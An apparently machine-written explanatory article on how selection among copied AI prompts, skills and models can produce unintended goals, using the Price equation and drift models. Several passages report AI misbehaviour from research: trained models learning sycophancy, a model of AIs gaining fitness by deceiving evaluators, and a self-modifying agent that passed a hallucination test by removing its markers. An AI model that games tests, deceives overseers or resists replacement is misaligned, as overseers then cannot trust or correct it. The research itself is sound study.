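# Unintended goals from selection among deployed AI agents and norms

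## What is copied and selected when AI agents are deployed

AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The people who run agents constantly copy the models, the prompts that instruct them, and the files that describe procedures for them to follow. Each version of something that can be copied, such as a model, prompt or file, is a *variant*. People copy some variants more than others and edit many of them along the way, so a population of agents can change much as a population of animals changes under natural selection. The population can also move towards an outcome that nobody gave an agent as a goal, such as longer conversations or software that is hard to switch off.

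A file of coding advice shows the process on a small scale. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted his diagnosis of what goes wrong when language models write code. The next day a GitHub repository appeared that turned the diagnosis into a few short rules for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code reads such a file at the start of every conversation, so the file is in effect part of the agent's *system prompt*, the standing instructions a deployed model receives before any user speaks. The repository had about 11,100 forks (copies under another user's account) by spring, according to mcp.directory's *Karpathy's CLAUDE.md, Annotated (2026)* (2026), and 22,632 on October 30, according to Agentpedia's *karpathy claude code skills guide* (2026). Users of Cursor, an AI code editor, pasted the same rules into Cursor's own format. In May a developer known as @mnilax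 tested the file on 30 codebases for six weeks and published a version with eight more rules (Agentpedia, 2026).

So the versions differ, each new one keeps much of the text it started from, and people copy some more than others. That is enough for evolution, though it does not show that the better rules won. mcp.directory attributes most of the repository's success to its name, "andrej-karpathy-skills", which brought in people searching for Karpathy's advice. If so, the rules were a *hitchhiking trait*, one that spreads because it occurs alongside a favoured trait (here a famous name) and not because it is favoured itself. Fork counts also overstate how often people change what they copy. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) started from 67,264 forks of six popular repositories of agent instructions and ended with 1,126 cases in which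 somebody had changed an existing set. About nine in ten forks had no changes more than five minutes after they were created.

### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970, the evolutionary geneticist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals differ in their traits (variation), copies tend to resemble what they were copied from (heredity), and individuals with different traits leave different numbers of copies. These conditions don't require genes or bodies, so they can also apply to AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI development meets all three.

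Under the third condition, a change counts as *selection* only if the trait itself causes some variants to be copied more than others. If people happen to pass on a curt prompt more often than a chatty one for reasons unrelated to curtness, the population still changes, but by chance, which is called *drift*. How much selection or drift can occur depends on who does the copying, how faithfully and how often. These factors vary a good deal, with a model's weights at one end of the range and norms at the other.

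### From weights to norms

When a company starts another instance of its model, or a user downloads an open one, the new copy has exactly the same weights, the numbers the model acquired in training. New variants therefore appear only when a developer trains or alters a model. For a closed model, only the developer decides which version runs and when to retire it, so the *generation time*, the time between one round of copying and the next, is roughly the gap between releases.

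Open models have more eventful lineages because developers fine-tune them, training them a little further on new data, and publish the results. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) treats such models as a tree in which every model except the first has exactly one parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps these trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection. Some models have far more descendants than others. IBM's granite-3.1 had eighteen direct children, of which thirteen were compressed copies and only two had children of their own. The whole family came to 147 models over five generations.

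Relatives in these trees resemble one another more than random pairs do, but two children of the same parent are on average more alike than either is to the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite, because siblings would differ by both children's errors, while each child would differ from the parent only by its own. Developers evidently make similar changes whichever model they start from. This is *copying bias*, change in a consistent direction introduced by the copying process itself. Some of it comes from software. A child's documentation is about half as long as its parent's, and in roughly 30% of derivative models it contains a phrase marking it as automatically generated. Laufer and colleagues measured labels and documentation, so their results don't show how far behaviour passes from parent to child.

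Companies copy system prompts from one another's agents as well as from their own earlier releases. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured the instructions and tool descriptions that 1,886 releases of five coding agents send to their models. In June 2025, 87% of the text segments in OpenCode, an open-source agent, matched segments in Claude Code. That autumn, up to 90% matched Codex, OpenAI's agent. By August 2026 the agents had diverged, and none shared more than 5% of its segments with the others. Each agent's releases still inherit most of their text from the previous release. Only 29% of updates changed a segment or a tool description, and the typical change affected 2% of the text or less. Generations can be short, since OpenCode put out 930 releases in about fourteen months.

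Developers who change an agent's instructions mostly know what they want. When they explained a change directly, 62% of the explanations concerned the model's behaviour, such as an agent editing files when the user had only asked a question. This is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection. Users seldom see these changes, and *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes that several parties can alter a system prompt at any time.

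Users also copy one another's prompts. The "Absolute Mode" prompt, for example, tells a chatbot to drop emojis, flattery and anything else meant to keep the user talking. It spread from a Reddit post to other forums, where people posted altered versions. One copy, Straico's *Absolute Mode Directive*, links to the Reddit post and gives two examples of the prompt's use.

How much ordinary software projects copy from one another is harder to judge. According to mcp.directory, most CLAUDE.md templates on GitHub now share the basic structure of the Karpathy file. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of such files, found that only 3.4% of projects' instruction sets share a paragraph word for word with the files of at least two other owners. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2025) found that 28.7% of lines were duplicates in the Cursor rules of 401 repositories.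 These findings are compatible, because single lines match more easily than paragraphs and neither test would detect a borrowed structure. The figures suggest that most projects write most of their own text. Projects that revised their Cursor rules did so every 16 days on average. Agents may already contribute to such revisions, since 24.5% of the edits to instruction files in the census carry an AI tool's mark, although the mark does not show which words the tool wrote.

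Skills are copied much more. A skill is a folder containing a text file that describes a procedure, which the agent loads when a task seems to match the skill's description. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. Nine months later, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026), in *GitSkills*, collected 3.8 million skill files from public repositories, of which 50.5% were byte-for-byte copies of another file in the collection. There is no central registry, and developers copy the folders directly. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, found fewer exact duplicates (14.6%) among 137,470 skills from a marketplace, but two thirds of the skills closely resembled at least one other, and in families of skills that share a name, 97% of the pairs were modified versions. In one pair, the second author added about 2,700 characters to a spreadsheet skill and left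 the original 10,600 unchanged. Zhu and colleagues caution that similarity does not prove one skill was derived from another, since two authors can write similar text independently.

Skills also face a second round of selection, because the agent chooses which ones to load. Wu and colleagues found that changes to a skill's metadata were the most common, at 18.2% of their cases, and 85% of those edits touched the description the agent reads when it chooses. People are therefore editing the text that determines whether a skill gets used. Agents can also revise skills, and *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) describes two research systems that work this way. In CoEvoSkills, agents write and refine their own skills. SkillClaw mines records of what agents did and turns recurring behaviour into revisions.

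An agent's memory is the notes it keeps from one session for the next. The agent normally copies these notes itself, and fidelity is poor because it summarises and rewrites them, which it may do every session. The practice is well established. Guidance on using memory makes up 10.6% to 12.7% of the instruction text in the latest releases of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code that Paixão and colleagues captured. But a memory usually stays with one user and has few descendants beyond its own later versions, unless something like SkillClaw turns it into a skill that others can adopt.

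Personas, the names and characters that prompts give to chatbots, spread more easily. *LLM App Squatting and Cloning* (Xie, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports 9,575 cases of cloning among custom chatbots and similar apps on six platforms. Other publishers made the copies, which are similar enough to the originals for text-comparison software to detect. The study counted existing copies, so it does not give a rate of copying.

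Protocols are shared formats for messages, tools or files, and they spread when developers adopt them, even though the exact wording can change completely. Claude Code could delegate work to subordinate agents from its first captured release. The other four agents in the Paixão study gained the same ability between June 2025 and March 2026, while the texts of all five were growing less alike. The developers may have imitated one another, or each may have thought of an obvious idea independently. Norms, meaning shared expectations about how to behave, can pass from agent to agent within a single conversation, but they are copied only as accurately as the agents imitate one another.

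### Selection and training

Training adjusts the weights of one model to reduce its errors or raise its score, whereas selection among deployed variants changes how many there are of each without altering the variants themselves. A model may finish training with little tendency to flatter, but flattery can still become more common if users keep passing on the prompts that bring it out. Dalla Riva (2026) separates the two processes formally in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*. His theorems about what a single model learns from a fixed body of text don't require a population, but he has to add heredity, variation and selection as explicit assumptions to draw conclusions about competing lineages of models.

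The processes influence each other. Heavily used variants produce more text and collect more user ratings. Some of the text enters later training data, as Dalla Riva notes, and companies can train their next model on the ratings. For this reason, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, propose studying training on human feedback as cultural selection on AI. A trait that began as a line in a popular prompt could become a disposition in a later model's weights, and every copy of that model would then have it.

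### Where the aim is

Suppose the chatbots in some population keep their users talking a little longer each month. The goal of longer conversations may be represented in the agent, through an instruction in its system prompt or through training. It may instead be represented only in the *selector*, meaning whoever or whatever decides which variants to keep and copy. For example, if a company tries two prompts and keeps the one with longer sessions, the goal is in the company's metric, even if neither prompt mentions it. The goal may also be represented in neither place. People who spend the most time with a chatbot have the most chances to recommend it, so long sessions could spread even if nobody measures or wants them.

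All three are cases of an *as-if goal*, an outcome that a population moves towards as though something aimed at it, whether or not any part of the system represents it. They have to be investigated differently. Inspecting the agent can reveal the aim only if the agent has it. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, found mostly operational detail and little about values, which is some reason not to expect a prompt to state what a population of agents is drifting or being pushed towards. If the aim is a company's metric, the company can see it. If no part of the system has the aim, the only evidence is the pattern of copying.

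The economist Armen Alchian described this last possibility in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that firms cannot know which decision will maximise profit, but that those that make a profit survive and the others fail, whatever their owners intended. He imagined travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and they look like good planners. In his account, imitation of successful firms plays the role of heredity.

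Richard Dawkins extended the idea from firms to culture in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where he coined the word "meme" for a tune, idea or fashion that spreads by imitation. A meme can spread without benefiting the people who carry it. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) adapted mathematical models from population genetics to describe how culture spreads. It distinguishes the changes learners make to what they have learned from their preferences about whom and what to copy. One such preference is for copying prestigious people, which spreads their other habits along with whatever made them prestigious, as seems to have happened with the Karpathy file.

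### Engagement, persistence and resource capture

To test whether a population is moving towards an as-if goal, researchers need to measure the outcome without examining anyone's intentions. *Engagement* is how much people use a variant: minutes per session, messages per conversation, or the share of users who return within a week. *Persistence* is how long a variant keeps running or stays in use, measurable as the time until an operator shuts it down or replaces it. *Resource capture* is the amount or share of a limited resource that a variant consumes or controls, such as computing time, money, access permissions or room in a model's input. Paixão and colleagues cite an example, a study of 35 releases of Qwen Code in which the text processed per task grew by about 70% while the underlying model stayed the same. This is a rise in resource use, but it could have many causes other than selection.

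These outcomes are distinct from *fitness*, the number of copies a variant leaves in a given environment, including itself if it survives. Persistence comes closest to fitness, but arguments about it can easily be circular, since the variants that survive are by definition the ones that persisted. A claim about persistence has content only if it is a prediction that variants with a particular trait, such as an agent's habit of arguing against its own replacement, will outlast variants without it. Engagement has no fixed relation to fitness. For example, people who wanted less engagement copied Absolute Mode.

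## How selection changes the traits of a population

A population of prompts can become more flattering because flattering prompts leave more copies than others, or because people add flattery as they copy. The Price equation gives the total change as the sum of these two effects. *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) applied the method to genes, but Price wanted a theory that would cover selection of any kind. In a paper published posthumously, Price (1995) hoped that his general concept of selection would contribute to a future "selection theory" as Ralph Hartley's concept of information had contributed to Claude Shannon's theory of communication.

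### The Price equation

The table shows four hypothetical prompts that are equally common. Each has a flattery score, which is 0 for a neutral prompt and would be negative for a curt one. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly under that prompt. The last column gives the prompt's fitness, which is its average number of copies per generation.

| Prompt | Flattery | Accuracy | Copies left |
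|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| D | 3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Mean flattery starts at 1.5. If people copy the prompts word for word, the mean in the next generation is (0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.9 + 2 × 1.1 + 3 × 1.2) / 4 = 1.675. The mean rises because there are now more copies of C and D and fewer of A and B, even though no prompt has become more flattering.

The general case takes only a few lines, which Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, sets out in full. Let qᵢ be the share of variant i in the parent generation and zᵢ the value of its trait. Let qᵢ′ be the share of the next generation that descends from i. The relative fitness of i is then wᵢ = qᵢ′ / qᵢ, which is above 1 if its line has gained ground. The average of w across the parents is always 1, because the shares add up to one in both generations. Finally, let Δzᵢ be the difference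 between the average trait of i's descendants and the trait of i itself. The mean trait in the new generation is Σ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ), so the change in the mean is

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

Since w averages 1, the first two sums equal E(wz) − E(w)E(z), where E stands for the average over the parents. That is the definition of the covariance of w and z. The result is the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

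The covariance is the *selection term*. It is positive when variants with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when the trait and the number of copies are unrelated. E(wΔz) is the *transmission term*, the average difference between copies and originals, weighted by how many copies each variant leaves. Copying errors that go equally in both directions cancel out in this term, so only biased copying contributes to it.

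In the example, the covariance is 0.175, which accounts for the whole rise in the mean from 1.5 to 1.675. If everyone who copies a prompt also removes 0.2 points of flattery from it, the transmission term is −0.2 and the mean ends at 1.475. The flattering prompts still leave the most copies, but the population is slightly less flattering than before. Any editing that removes more than 0.175 points per round reverses the effect of selection.

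Biologists can usually ignore the transmission term, because errors in copying DNA aren't biased towards any particular trait. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues that culture is different, since people forget, simplify and improve what they learn in consistent ways. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each of whom learned from five singers in the previous generation, and measured the songs' complexity by how unpredictable they were. In one simulation, simple songs attracted more learners, who copied them without bias. In another, learners chose their teachers at random but simplified what they heard. In a third, singers of elaborate songs had the most prestige and so attracted the most learners, but the learners lost so much detail that songs became simpler anyway. The graphs of average song complexity look almost identical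 in all three simulations.

A steady rise in flattery among deployed prompts could therefore come from people preferring to copy flattering prompts, from changes made during copying (transmission effects), or from both. Distinguishing these requires counting the copies and comparing each copy with its original. Psychologists have occasionally done this for human culture. Nettle cites an experiment by Eriksson and Coultas in which people chose which stories to read and then retold them, and both the choosing and the retelling favoured disgusting content. Prompts and skill files should be easier to study than stories, because a repository's history often records which text came from which. Laufer and colleagues found a transmission effect on Hugging Face, where documentation halved from one model to its derivatives.

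Counting descendants requires that each copy have identifiable parents. A forked repository has one parent, but a system prompt that a developer assembled from last month's release, a competitor's prompt and several blog posts has many, and at some point it stops making sense to ask how many descendants each parent left. Nettle thinks much of human culture is like this, and he doubts that fitness is well defined there. It may be no better defined for an agent's memory, which the agent and its user revise together over many sessions.

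Gardner and Nettle also stress that the Price equation is an identity. It is true by definition, and predicting anything from it requires further assumptions. If the four prompts keep their copying rates and nobody edits them, mean flattery will rise again in the next round, to about 1.84. But the equation can't be used to predict whether the rates will stay the same. The mean also cannot rise above 3, the score of the most flattering prompt, unless someone writes a more flattering one.

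### Traits that go together

The covariance also applies to accuracy. Mean accuracy starts at 0.825 and falls to 0.8125 after one round of exact copying. Even if the people who copy these prompts care only about flattery and never check the answers, accuracy falls because the flattering prompts happen to be less accurate. Inaccuracy is a hitchhiking trait here, and someone who looked only at what the users wanted would not have predicted its spread.

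Selecting for one trait can also change others, an effect animal breeders have long known as a *correlated response*. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*).

In 1983 Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a way to separate direct selection on a trait from selection on traits correlated with it. *Reproductive success of captively bred and naturally spawned Chinook salmon* applies this method. The researchers counted how many of each fish's offspring returned as adults, and had data on its body size and the date it reached the spawning grounds. A regression of offspring number on body size alone gives the *selection differential* for size, which is the total association and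 includes any effect of arrival date. A regression on both traits gives the *selection gradient* for each, which estimates its effect with the other held fixed.

For the four prompts, a regression of copies on flattery has a slope of 0.14, so each extra point of flattery goes with 0.14 more copies. The covariance between flattery and accuracy is −0.0875. In Lande and Arnold's framework, the correlated response in accuracy is the product of these two numbers, −0.01225, which is nearly all of the fall of 0.0125. The rest arises because the copy counts don't lie exactly on a straight line. In general, only the part of the covariance that passes to the next generation contributes to the response, but exact copying passes on all of it.

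The method can mislead, though. In the same example, a regression of copies on both traits gives accuracy a gradient of −0.33, as if users avoided accurate prompts, when by assumption they ignore accuracy. The two traits are so closely correlated (−0.94) that the regression cannot separate their effects, and the accuracy term absorbs the slight curve in the effect of flattery. More data would help only if it included some flattering prompts that were accurate, and unmeasured traits would still be a problem.

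An experiment is a more reliable way to tell whether selection favours a trait itself or the trait merely goes along with fitness. In 1982 the biologist Malte Andersson cut and glued the tail feathers of male widowbirds, and the males with lengthened tails had more mating success. His result suggests that the long tail itself is favoured, at least for mating, whereas Soubki and colleagues describe it as a trait that merely goes along with fitness. A similar experiment is easy to run on prompts. A researcher can rewrite a prompt to be more accurate and just as flattering, release both versions, and count the copies of each.

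### How long a variant takes to spread

The direction of change is often less important than the speed. Suppose there are only two variants, and the better one leaves 1 + s copies for every copy that the other leaves. The number s is the *selection coefficient*. If the better variant has a share p of the population, its share in the next generation is

p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + sp)

and the change is sp(1 − p) / (1 + sp). This is the selection term of the Price equation again, for a trait that equals 1 in one variant and 0 in the other. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* makes the same point about the share of any one type in a population. When s is small, the change is close to

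dp/dt = sp(1 − p)

which is the *replicator equation* for two variants. With more than two, each share pᵢ changes at the rate pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), where fᵢ is the fitness of the variant and f̄ the average fitness of the population. So a variant that people like can still lose ground if the others improve faster.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the variants are equally common and close to zero when either is rare, so the share follows an S-shaped curve. The odds, p / (1 − p), grow by a factor of 1 + s in every generation. For the share to go from 1% to 99%, the odds have to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, which takes ln(9801) / ln(1 + s) generations.

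| Selection coefficient | Generations from 1% to 99% | With daily copying | With weekly copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 924 | 2.5 years | 18 years |
| 0.05 | 188 | 6 months | 3.6 years |
| 0.1 | 96 | 3 months | 1.8 years |
| 0.5 | 23 | 3 weeks | 5 months |

Generation time therefore matters about as much as the strength of selection. A prompt with a 5% advantage that is copied daily takes roughly as long to spread as one with a 50% advantage that is copied weekly. With a 5% advantage and weekly copying, a prompt takes so long to spread that the underlying model would probably be replaced several times first, and a prompt that people like with one model may not suit the next.

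The starting share matters much less, because the time a variant takes to spread depends on it only logarithmically. At s = 0.1, a variant that starts a hundred times rarer needs 48 more generations. But a rare variant looks negligible for most of its rise. CSHL Press' *Chapter 17 Answers*, which accompany the textbook *Evolution*, work through an example in which a type with a 10% advantage starts with odds of one to 100,000. After 100 generations the odds are still only 0.138, a share of about 12%. The type reaches 50% 21 generations later, and it would pass 99% after another 48. Someone who checked the population's average behaviour once a month could easily miss the growth in the first hundred generations and mistake the later rise for a sudden change in preferences. Plotting the odds on a logarithmic scale makes the growth visible early, since constant selection produces a straight line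 with a slope of about s, as Barton (2016) shows in a lecture on population genetics.

### When chance outweighs selection

All this assumes a population large enough for chance effects to average out. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, explains these effects, called drift, using the standard Wright–Fisher model. The population has a fixed number of places, N. Each new copy's parent is drawn at random, and better variants are somewhat more likely to be drawn. Even if neither variant is better, a variant's share p moves up or down each generation, typically by about √(p(1 − p)/N).

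With 100 copies split evenly between two prompts, chance changes each prompt's share by about 5 percentage points per generation, while a 5% advantage changes it by only 1.2. Selection still tends to have the larger effect in the long run, because its changes all go in the same direction and add up, whereas the random changes partly cancel and their total grows only with the square root of time. The two totals are equal after about 17 generations, and selection's is larger from then on.

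In a smaller population, drift may carry one variant to 100% before selection has much effect. Drift alone takes on the order of N generations to do this, and over that time selection shifts the share by roughly Ns × p(1 − p). When s is much smaller than 1/N, this shift is small and chance decides the outcome.

A formula that the geneticist Motoo Kimura published in 1962 gives the probability that the better of two variants eventually takes over a population. When the variants start with equal shares and the better one's advantage, s, is small, this probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−Ns)), where N is the population size. For a 5% advantage, the probability is 99% in a population of 100 and 62% in a population of 10. A small company that keeps ten copies of its prompts in use will therefore settle on the worse of two nearly equal prompts more than a third of the time.

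Chance still matters in large populations. A new variant begins as a single copy, and with a 5% advantage it has only about a one in ten chance of spreading, however large the population. Most slightly better prompts therefore disappear before anyone notices them. The N in the formulas reflects how many independent choices people make about what to copy, not simply how many copies exist. If 20,000 people fork a repository because the same few accounts recommended it, the relevant number may be closer to the number of accounts.

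Luck also complicates the Price equation, because a prompt that leaves many copies by accident contributes to the covariance just as a good one does. Gardner addresses this by replacing the actual number of copies each variant left with the expected number. Estimating that number requires repeating the experiment or observing enough copies of each variant.

### Selection among outputs in training

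The same arithmetic applies to training a single model. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model produce answers, score them, and adjust its weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Soubki and colleagues treat every pair of a prompt and an answer as a member of a population. A pair's share of the population is its probability of occurring, and its fitness is the factor by which one training step multiplies that probability. The Price equation follows from these definitions. For a trait of the text itself, such as agreement with the user, the transmission term is zero, because the same text is equally agreeable whichever version of the model wrote it. Any change in the trait's average must therefore come from the covariance between the trait and fitness.

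To see whether this could produce sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what the user suggests, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in a control group, the questions came with a hint from the user, such as a guess that the answer was D. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The model earned a reward for the correct answer and nothing extra for agreeing. Each group had three runs of 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update. The researchers tested the model on 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints, and measured how much more often it chose a wrong option when the user suggested it.

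Changing the wrong hint had almost no effect on the final models trained with no hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time. When the hints were right half the time, one run in three produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint. Two runs in three did so at both 75% and 90%. The control group answered 99% of the questions correctly when they came without a hint, so the task was within the model's ability. Runs in the same group differed only in their random draws, so chance apparently determined whether a model learned arithmetic or learned to follow the user's hints.

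At each update, the researchers estimated the covariances from about a thousand sampled answers per version of the test. The estimates added up to within 0.016 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means that the model always copies the hint. This agreement shows that a manageable sample is enough to track a trait through training. It does not confirm a theory of how sycophancy arises, because the equation is an identity.

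Whether sycophancy was hitchhiking in this experiment depends on the definition. Soubki and colleagues count a trait as hitchhiking if it changes through selection without being an explicit target of the reward. But copying a hint that is right nine times in ten often earns the reward, so training favoured it quite directly, as a shortcut. Their simulation is a cleaner case. Each of its 8,192 prompt–answer pairs has a hidden quality that determines its chance of reward and a trait that correlates with quality but has no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

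They found a similar pattern inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, during training on school maths problems. They followed 15 internal features, which are patterns of activity that a separate tool had extracted from the network. Features that were initially more active in correct answers generally became stronger, and those more active in wrong answers generally became weaker, mostly within the first three to five updates. Five features with no initial link to correctness changed little overall. The researchers trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, which kept the transmission term at zero but would often be impractical in real training.

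These results concern the outputs of one model in training, not variants that people copy from each other. They are relevant to deployed agents mainly because the mathematics is the same and the measurements are much better than any we have for deployed prompts. The method also needs the updated model to calculate each change, so it can explain changes but not forecast them.

### When variation is designed

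In Darwin's theory, selection can build up useful traits from undirected variation, so adaptation doesn't require foresight. Changes to AI agents, however, are usually directed. Developers edit a system prompt to get a particular change in behaviour, and research systems such as CoEvoSkills have agents refine their own skills. In the Price equation, these improvements belong to the transmission term. Nettle points out that Lamarck's theory also places the source of adaptation in this term, since it holds that organisms change in a useful direction and pass the change on.

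In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) asks how evolutionary theory changes if AIs design their own successors. He starts from a theorem that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. If the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself and copies are exact, mean fitness rises each generation by the variance of fitness divided by its mean, so it can never fall. In the four-prompt example, the average number of copies would rise from 1 to 1.025.

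The guarantee no longer holds once copies differ from their originals. In biology, a type with very high fitness can lose to a less fit one if most small changes to the fitter type ruin it, an effect known as survival of the flattest. Similarly, a prompt that works very well only in its exact wording might lose to a mediocre one that still works after careless editing. Harris considers much larger changes that don't reverse. He models AI development as an infinite tree of programs in which no program occurs twice. Each program designs successors with certain probabilities. Humans cannot control these probabilities, but they do control fitness, because they decide how much computing power each program's descendants get.

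In this model, fitness need not increase, and it can decline to zero if every program designs a slightly worse successor and there are no other branches. The *lineage exponent*, the long-run growth factor per generation of a program's whole line of descendants, determines which branch wins. Because growth multiplies across generations, this is a geometric mean. A line whose programs average 2 copies in one generation and 0.5 in the next is back at its original size after two generations, although its arithmetic average is 1.25. A line that steadily leaves 1.1 copies per generation grows nearly sevenfold in twenty generations. A highly capable program that designs poor successors therefore has worse long-run prospects than a mediocre one that designs good successors.

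Harris then finds conditions under which fitness does rise. If every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, one that only reproduces itself unchanged, and if fitness has an upper limit, then mean fitness converges to the highest value that any line can reach or approach. The locked copies preserve past successes, so a bad design cannot destroy them. Old model releases that remain available could serve the same purpose. Without an upper limit on fitness, the result fails because a new program can be so successful that it swamps the locked copies and then produces mostly bad successors.

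High fitness is good for people only if they allocate computing power to the right programs. Harris considers AIs whose fitness is the sum of their real capability and their success at deceiving the humans who evaluate them. Under the conditions above, both rise to their maximum. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving people, though programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

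The deception result depends heavily on the assumption that the two parts are inherited independently, so a program can have the maximum of both. If deception took effort away from real work, the population would settle on the combination with the highest total, which might include little deception. Harris also leaves out communication between AIs, merging of programs, and reactions by AIs and humans to each other's behaviour. The last omission matters most for deployed agents, since a company that noticed deception would presumably change its criteria.

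In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (November 2026), Lo and Zhao asked how much faster directed variation is. In their model, individuals choose between two actions. In each generation only one action succeeds, the same one for everyone, and those who chose the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a line grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose it, because then some survive either way. Choosing it with some other frequency f lowers the long-run growth rate by p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)), a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

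The environment then changes, raising p from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves optimally for the new environment, while the rest still choose the first action 40% of the time. Under what Lo and Zhao call Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed, and the population adapts only as the descendants of the rare optimal individuals take over. Under Lamarckian evolution, the others also learn, closing 10% of the remaining gap to the optimum in each generation and passing on what they have learned. Agent-directed evolution adds a search before the learning. The agent generates one or more variants of its behaviour, each closing a random fraction of the gap, up to half, and an outside evaluator picks the best.

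Lo and Zhao simulated 200,000 histories. On average, the Darwinian population took 145 generations to cut the lost growth to 1% of its initial value, and the Lamarckian one took 22. With agent-directed search, the average was 6.2 generations if the agent tried one variant at a time and 3.9 if it tried ten. Much of the Darwinian delay occurs because the well-adapted line is rare, as in the spread times above. Learners don't have to wait for that line to spread, but a Darwinian population does, and it would never adapt if the line did not exist.

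These figures shouldn't be taken as estimates for real agents, because the model assumes that every lesson and every variant is an improvement. Harris's model doesn't assume this, so fitness can fall in it. Even with these favourable assumptions, Lamarckian evolution would be slower in the long run than Darwinian evolution if learning closed less than about 8% of the gap per generation. Slow learners would improve just enough to keep competing with the lineage that was correct from the start.

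Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agent then approaches the wrong behaviour exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one, and generating more variants gets it there sooner. By the evaluator's measure, the agent is improving. They cite a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose agents rewrite their own code. One agent got a perfect score on a test meant to detect made-up tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on.

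In their model the population eventually recovers, because reproduction depends on real success and the line with the right behaviour outgrows the misled one. Recovery is slow when the error is small. If the evaluator aimed for 0.55 instead of 0.6, the lost growth would shrink at about a sixteenth of the Darwinian rate. Recovery also requires that some member of the population still has the right behaviour, and that copying depends on something other than the evaluator's opinion. Deployed agents may not meet the second condition. If users rate flattering answers highly and also pass on the prompts that produce them, selection has the same error as the evaluator and will not correct it.

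## An experiment in which prompts adapt and no agent knows the aim

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) let selection act on the prompts of working agents, whereas the four flattering prompts in the worked example were hypothetical. They ran small populations of agents in a simulated market for arithmetic, removed the agents that went bankrupt, and replaced them with altered copies of profitable ones. The agents became far more accurate under one payment rule, but cheap and almost always wrong under another. This happened even though the second rule did not favour wrong answers over right ones and no agent knew what the rule was.

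### How the markets worked

Each population had 20 agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. A run began with 20 rewritten versions of a two-sentence prompt that told the agent it worked for an arithmetic service and should submit its answer with a tool. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong.

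In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and agents could write as much as they liked. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token they wrote. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write, and companies usually charge by the token.) An agent whose balance fell below zero left the population. To replace it, the researchers drew a parent at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation". The new agent also started with 1,000 units.

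A neutral condition had no money. In each round, two randomly chosen agents left and were replaced by rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. This kept variation and heredity, but only chance determined which prompts were copied more. Each of the three conditions had ten runs.

Both markets were harsh, and the average agent initially lost a little over 200 units per round. In the token market, it wrote 309 tokens per answer, so it earned 100 units, paid 309 and lost 209. After four rounds it had 164 units left, and in the fifth it went bankrupt. An agent that never wrote more than 100 tokens could not go bankrupt. In the accuracy market, a right answer earned 100 units and a wrong one lost 400, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Initial accuracy was 37%, which meant an average loss of 215 units per round.

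### What happened to the populations

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents removed per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
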